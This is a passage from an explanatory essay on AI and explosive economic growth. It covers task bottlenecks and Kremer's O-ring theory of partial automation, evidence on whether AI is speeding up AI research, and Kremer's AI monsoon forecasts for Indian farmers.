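Much of the disagreement is about bottlenecks. Benjamin Jones uses farming as his example. In 2018 one farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours, but corn has become so cheap that harvests like that add little to GDP. Agriculture has fallen from about half of the American economy to a couple of percent. As an economy gets better at producing something, a smaller share of its spending goes to it, and growth depends more on whatever improves slowly. Self-driving cars, for instance, would replace drivers without getting anyone across town much faster.

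Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson used what he considered a standard value for how well tasks substitute for one another, and got a fourfold rise. Erdil and Besiroglu also account for displaced workers moving to the remaining tasks, and their formula gives an eightfold rise with Davidson's value. If AI takes over 90% of tasks, their central example gives a hundredfold rise, which would mean explosive growth unless it took decades. But if a quarter of tasks remain unautomated and tasks substitute poorly for one another, output rises only eightfold. Over ten years, that is growth of 23% a year, which is below the threshold for explosive growth.

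So the answer depends on two numbers that nobody knows well. The usual estimates of substitution describe labour and machinery in past economies, which may be a poor guide to individual tasks in an automated one. (Kremer's O-ring theory, in which one badly done task can ruin a whole product, has a similar logic.)

Recent models have not settled whether AI could cause explosive growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises both sides. In Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's model (2026), AI automates the production of goods and ideas, but the tasks still left to people slow growth. Davidson and colleagues (2026) find that output can still head towards infinity despite bottlenecks, provided that automation advances fast enough. Both results can be true, so the disagreement is largely about how quickly the last tasks will be automated.

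### Harder ideas, physical limits and regulation

The ratio of 0.32 already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so this is less of a problem than it first appears. With β at 0.9, the ratio would have to fall below 0.1 to stop growth accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu think the growing difficulty of finding ideas is very unlikely to prevent explosive growth on its own. It matters more if land or energy is also scarce, because that would lower β.

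Physical limits exist, but they may be a long way off. Only about 1.5% of habitable land is built up, and sunlight supplies roughly a thousand times the energy people use. Even if output needed built-up land in fixed proportion, it could grow by a factor of about 67 before the land ran out, which would take about 16 years at 30% a year. The speed of construction is a more immediate worry. China has sustained growth of around 10% a year, but it did so by catching up with technology that already existed. Experiments also take time, and Benjamin Jones notes that an AI that needed a larger particle collider would have to wait for someone to build it.

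Governments could also delay explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to work more like nuclear arms control, which limits weapons imperfectly, than like the regulation of nuclear power. They point out that from the 1780s England banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out. Those bans were meant to keep technology from foreigners, though, and Jones is more concerned about doctors, lawyers and public-sector unions blocking its use at home. Davidson replies that a single country allowing full automation would be enough, because its economy would eventually outgrow all the others. That seems right if the country can get the chips and materials it needs, but the delay could still be long.

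### Steady growth at the frontier

Income per person in the richest countries has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years. In Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu defended the case for explosive growth. The objection was that electricity, industrial chemistry and computers each transformed daily life without visibly changing American growth, which gives reason to doubt that AI would be different.

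Supporters of the explosive-growth argument reply that none of those technologies made it possible to add workers through investment. Each automated some tasks and left people to do the rest. On this view, the theory predicts steady growth between the fall in birth rates and the arrival of AI workers. Roodman adds that economists have no simple explanation for why growth has been so constant. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s with little effect on economic growth.

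This explains the past but doesn't show that anything is about to change. The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth in American data up to about 2014, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to capital. Five of his seven tests gave evidence against an approaching explosion, and the other two suggested one around 2100. Davidson took these results as a reason to expect no explosive growth before 2040, but gave them little weight for later decades.

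### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

A smaller version of the loop could begin before AI changes the wider economy. Ord explains that the amount of AI labour is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run, so by making software more efficient, these researchers can increase their own numbers without waiting for the economy to grow. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explicitly links this to growth theory by treating efficiency gains as population growth for AI workers.

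Here, A stands for the efficiency of AI software. Progress accelerates if ψ/(1−φ) is above 1, even without any contribution from β. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates of this ratio by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, far above the 0.32 for the whole economy. If those values held after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months.

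Ord doubts that such a process would head towards infinity. Each trip around the loop takes time, for example to train a new model, and growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if that time shrinks towards zero. If the time has a fixed minimum, growth could still be extremely fast.

The evidence so far is mixed. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluation group METR reports that the length of mostly software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now manage tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. But according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its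 production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

These findings are compatible because METR measures what AI can do, while Google DeepMind was measuring how fast its research advances. Bottleneck models predict roughly this gap while people remain involved in most of the work. The gap is weak evidence about what would happen after full automation, which is the case the more dramatic estimates describe. Google DeepMind's account has also shifted. In an interview reported by The News International on November 29, the company's executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, current productivity gains are below the level needed for a self-sustaining acceleration but are probably getting closer to it.

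## Kremer's O-ring theory and his own work on AI for poor countries

While others applied his population model to AI, Kremer worked mainly on poverty. He taught at a school in rural Kenya after college, took a doctorate at Harvard and began running field experiments in Kenya in 1994. In an interview in Ogden's *Michael Kremer’s Approach To Economics* (2026), he recalls that a friend at a charity had to pick seven schools for a sponsorship program. Kremer suggested picking 14 and choosing seven of them at random, so that the schools in the program could be compared with those left out. He shared the Nobel Prize with Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo for experiments of this kind. He moved from Harvard to the University of Chicago, where he directed the Development Innovation Lab, and then joined the World Bank.

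Kremer published another influential model in 1993, the O-ring theory, which economists now use to study the effects of automating part of a job.

### The O-ring theory

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because cold weather made one kind, the O-ring seals, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production on this kind of failure. Making a product takes n tasks. A worker's skill, q, is the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, after that worker's task. A q of 0.95 could mean a 95% chance of doing the task perfectly and a 5% chance of ruining the product. Expected output is

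Y = k^c × n × B × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where k is capital, c is the exponent on capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when nobody makes a mistake.

Because the skills multiply, small flaws compound quickly. If ten workers each have a q of 0.9, the product keeps only 35% of its full value (0.9^10). With a q of 0.95, it keeps 60%. Firms would also give the better workers more equipment, since they waste less of it. With c at 1/3 and the same cost of capital, the better workers would earn about 2.25 times as much, although each is only about 6% more skilled. Kremer offered this as one reason wages differ so much between rich and poor countries.

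The model also explains why skilled people tend to work together. A firm with nine excellent workers loses more from hiring a careless tenth worker than a firm with nine careless workers does, so it will pay more for a skilled one.

### Automating part of a job

Suppose machines take over some of the ten tasks and do them perfectly, while people still do the rest with a q of 0.9.

| Tasks done by machines | Share of full value | Gain from perfecting one more task |
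|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Perfecting one task raises the product's value only from 0.35 to 0.39. But the better machines do everything else, the more the remaining human work matters. Removing the last worker's mistakes is worth about two and a half times as much when machines do the other nine tasks as when people do.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that workers can spend the time they save on the tasks they keep. Suppose one worker does all ten tasks, and a machine takes over five of them and does them equally well. The worker then has twice as long for each of the other five. If that halves the mistakes, q rises from 0.9 to 0.95 on those tasks, and the product's value rises by about 31%. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation. They also expect the usual measures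 of "exposure" to AI, which add up the tasks a machine could do, to overstate how many workers it will displace when tasks depend on one another.

Some evidence suggests that the links between tasks matter. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) found that the steps people hand over to AI tend to be consecutive, and that AI does less of a job when the steps it could do are scattered. But none of this guarantees that workers gain. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of lawyers whose work is 90% automated. They might focus on strategy and attract more clients, or there might be fewer lawyers. He also warns that the effect on wages is harder to predict once full automation becomes a realistic threat.

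As the table shows, quality rises little when machines improve only a task or two, but automation also saves labour. If machines do nine of the ten tasks, ten workers who used to make one product together can each make one alone. Output would then be about 26 times as high, before counting the cost of the machines, with a factor of ten from the extra products and 2.6 from better quality. Beyond that point, more machines add nothing unless there are more people or they work faster, because each product still needs a person.

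Kremer's two models suggest different conclusions about AI's effect on growth. In the population model, the number of inventors matters because everybody can use a successful idea, even if a thousand other inventors fail. In the O-ring theory, one worker's mistake can ruin a product even when the other nine workers do their jobs well. The population model therefore points towards explosive growth, while the O-ring theory implies that even a vast AI workforce can be held up by one step that only people can do.

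The conflict mostly concerns the period when AI can do most tasks but not all. If AI could do every task well, the O-ring theory would give no reason to expect people to hold output back. Research may also suffer less from weak steps than manufacturing does, because a failed experiment does not usually destroy the successful ones. But the O-ring theory still applies to a discovery that depends on a long chain of correct steps.

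### Bottlenecks in poor countries

Kremer's O-ring paper is about development rather than machines. In its model, halving workers' skill in just two tasks, such as maintenance and accounting, cuts output by 75%. It also cuts the return to skill in all the other tasks by 75%, so people have less reason to get an education. High wages for a scarce skill should attract people to learn it, but Kremer pointed out that markets may not fix bottlenecks in public goods such as electricity, policing and roads.

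Ogden reads Kremer's field experiments in this light, as tests of which constraints are worth removing. One constraint Kremer has worked on is lack of information. He co-founded Precision Development (PxD), a nonprofit that sends farmers advice by phone, and sits on its board.

Some of the best evidence on such services comes from a randomized trial with rice farmers in the Indian state of Odisha, which PxD published in 2025. The Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) summarizes the results. Advice that combined farming and weather information raised profits by $4.50 to $13 per farmer on average, and by $30 to $47 in areas that had too much rain. As Odisha's phone service grew from 1.4 million to 5 million farmers, its annual cost fell from $0.76 per farmer to less than $0.20. Even the lowest estimate of the average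 gain, $4.50, is about six times the earlier cost of $0.76. But one of the trial's four authors is PxD's chief economist, and the commission is based at Kremer's lab in Chicago, so neither source is independent of the people who run these services.

### Why the start of the monsoon matters

Farmers without irrigation do best if they plant just after continuous rain begins, because their crops get a longer season. If they plant after an early shower and a dry spell follows, the seeds may not germinate, and the farmers lose the money they spent on them. Farmers also decide which crops to grow and how much land to plant based on how long they expect the season to last.

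India's weather service forecasts when the monsoon will reach Kerala, at the southern tip of the country, but that date has little relation to when the rain starts elsewhere. A useful forecast has to be local and distinguish the real start from a false one. In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, which Kremer co-authored, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) used a definition from agronomy. The season starts with the first five-day wet spell that brings at least the usual rainfall for such a spell in that area, provided that no ten-day dry spell follows within 30 days. They counted only dates after the monsoon had reached Kerala, because farmers said they did not regard April and May rain as the monsoon.

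### Choosing and blending the models

Conventional forecasting programs simulate the physics of the atmosphere on supercomputers. AI models learn from past weather instead, and some can run on a desktop computer. In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026), Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, again including Kremer, tested how well six AI models and one conventional model predicted the start of the monsoon. They started the forecasts on fixed dates each season, regardless of when the rain came, so that the test could reveal false alarms.

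The monsoon starts only once a year, and most of the models were trained on weather data up to about 2018, so there were few unseen seasons to test them on. The researchers also tested them on 1965 to 1978, before the models' main training data begin. Up to 15 days ahead, nearly all the models predicted the start of the monsoon more accurately than the average historical date did, and in central India their errors were typically about two days smaller. Beyond 15 days, most did no better than the average date.

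They chose two models. AIFS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, learns entirely from data. Google's NeuralGCM combines the physics of air movement with a neural network for smaller-scale processes. The University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth announced that these two had consistently outperformed the others. But in their paper, Masiwal and colleagues reported that no model was best across all measures and regions, and that they rejected some for practical reasons. Google's GenCast, for example, did well but took about 100 times as much computing as the other AI models.

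Aitken and colleagues wanted a forecast to beat what a sensible farmer already knows, including that the rain has not started yet. In one area, the historical record gives a 9% chance that the season will start in the week after June 26. If it has not started by June 26, the chance is 42%. On their own, the two AI models did not reliably beat odds updated in this way when forecasting more than a week ahead.

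The final forecast combined the two models with odds based on 124 years of Indian rain-gauge records. A regression took in the updated historical odds for each of the next four weeks, along with the wettest five days and driest ten days that each AI model predicted. It then calculated the probability that the season would start in each of those weeks, or later. If a model predicted heavy rain at a time of year when early rain usually stops again, the regression gave that prediction less weight. It could also rely more on the AI models for the coming week and more on the historical record for later weeks.

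Aitken and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened. For one week ahead, the blend scored about 15% better than the updated odds in 2000–2024. Across all four weeks, it scored 5–10% better than the fixed historical odds. The improvement was smaller in 1965–1978. The recent figures may slightly overstate the improvement because the AI models had trained on many of those years, though the researchers found no sign that this made much difference.

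### The 2025 season

India's agriculture ministry texted the forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 13 states and updated them every week. PxD tested the wording with farmers, who found percentages easier to understand alongside a ratio out of 100.

The season was a hard test. The monsoon reached the Indian mainland on May 24, eight days early, and news coverage suggested that the rest of the country would have early rain too. By May 29 the monsoon had stopped moving north. PxD's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* puts the pause at 20 days, while Aitken and colleagues say only that it lasted more than two weeks. In forecasts started on May 20, both AI models had predicted the early rain in the south and then almost three dry weeks across much of central India. The blended forecasts scored about 20% better than the fixed historical odds that year,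 partly because the historical odds did unusually badly. The blend was about as accurate as in a normal year.

This is strong evidence that the forecasts were useful in 2025, because the researchers archived each forecast publicly when they made it. But it covers only one season, and the pause affected many areas at once, so the evidence is weaker than the number of areas suggests.

Forecasts also reached many areas too late. They covered 28 areas, each two degrees of latitude and longitude across. In seven of them, the season had already started by the agronomic definition before any forecast went out, and in five more the only forecast arrived one to three days after the start. Aitken and colleagues reasonably left these 12 areas out of their accuracy figures, since the model did not cause the delay. But even an accurate forecast was of little use to farmers there for planting, because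 it came after the rain.

### What farmers gain

Accurate forecasts help only if farmers act on them. The Innovation Commission counts six rigorous randomized trials of weather forecasts, and farmers changed what they did in five of them. In the sixth, in the Indian state of Maharashtra, farmers received up to a hundred messages a month that mixed weather with prices and crop advice, and they may have paid little attention to the forecasts. Four trials found gains of between $5 and $141 per farmer, though the estimate from the trial in Colombia is imprecise.

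The trial closest to the 2025 program shared a monsoon forecast with villages in Telangana, in southern India. Farmers planted more land and spent 34% more before the harvest if they had expected a shorter season than the forecast predicted, and cut back if they had expected a longer one. Food consumption rose by 7% overall.

These trials tested other forecasts in other places and years, so they do not measure the effect of the messages sent in 2025. PxD also reports that 90% of farmers surveyed found forecasts useful for planting decisions, but that survey followed a 2024 pilot. The pilot used a different onset forecast, and most recipients received only a forecast of total seasonal rainfall.

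Kremer's estimate that the program probably generates more than $100 for farmers per dollar spent is therefore a projection, though not an outlandish one. The program cost about $0.027 per farmer, including less than half a cent for sending the messages, so an average gain of $2.70 would be enough. At $5 per farmer, the bottom of the range from the trials, the ratio would be about 185 to 1. But the average has to include everyone who ignored the message or got it after the rain had started. The cost is low partly because Google and the European centre had already built the models and made them freely available.

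The figure may be hard to confirm even with good data. Aitken and colleagues argue that a single season's profits are not enough to tell whether a forecast was worth having. A cautious farmer might buy hardier seed in response to a risk of drought, and be better off for the protection despite earning less in a normal year. They recommend measuring whether farmers change their decisions, which is a sensible test of whether forecasts are useful but does not put a dollar value on them.

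### Why governments pay for forecasts

Forecasts are nonrival, like the ideas in Kremer's population model, and farmers can easily pass them on. Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh, told the University of Chicago institute that he had shared his with other farmers nearby. Sharing helps the neighbours but hurts any company trying to sell subscriptions, and the Innovation Commission concludes that governments should usually provide forecasts free. Another reason is Kremer's earlier finding in Kenya that demand for deworming pills fell sharply when families had to pay even a small part of the cost.

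Governments also have a practical advantage in reaching farmers. India's government has a registry of more than 100 million farmers' phone numbers. Countries without one could use radio, which is cheap per listener, but its messages can't be as specific to each area.

Kremer said in October 2026 that Ethiopia is now following India's example. Two Arab development funders had already announced support for bringing digital farming advice and weather forecasts to 10 million farmers there. Many countries have much shorter rainfall records than India. When Aitken and colleagues cut the number of years in the Indian record, the historical odds became less accurate, but the blended forecast lost little accuracy. This is encouraging for East Africa, although the test used Indian rainfall data.

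### What Kremer has said about AI

Kremer spoke at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, according to the Innovation Commission, and a headline in *The Tribune* the following month reported his view that India was on track to use AI for the public good. On October 8, a week after joining the World Bank, he spoke at the New Delhi launch of its *World Development Report 2026* (2026). He used the monsoon forecasts to argue that governments have an important role where an application of AI could do a lot of good but offers companies little profit. According to IANS's *India’s progress in AI holds lessons for wider developing economies* (2026), he also called for a "full stack approach", meaning that AI projects need people and institutions as well as software to reach large numbers. The 2025 program fits that description, since it depended on rain gauges, a list of phone numbers and carefully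 tested messages as much as on the models.

The World Bank had published the report in August, before Kremer took office, so its conclusions are not necessarily his. The Bank advises poor countries to start with existing AI tools and then adapt them to local languages, data and institutions, and expects adaptation to bring the biggest benefits. It favours "small AI", meaning cheap tools that work through basic phones and weak internet connections. In one heading, it says that AI "can do in a decade what might otherwise take a century". But it expects AI to raise productivity and growth only slowly in countries that lack reliable electricity, good schools and usable data. The Bank mainly hopes that AI will give poor countries access to expertise that rich ones already have, which is different from speeding up growth at the technological frontier.

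In a statement on his appointment, published by the World Bank, Kremer said that new technologies create "huge opportunities to boost growth and human well-being". He did not discuss explosive growth or the risks of advanced AI in that statement or in the remarks that IANS reported.
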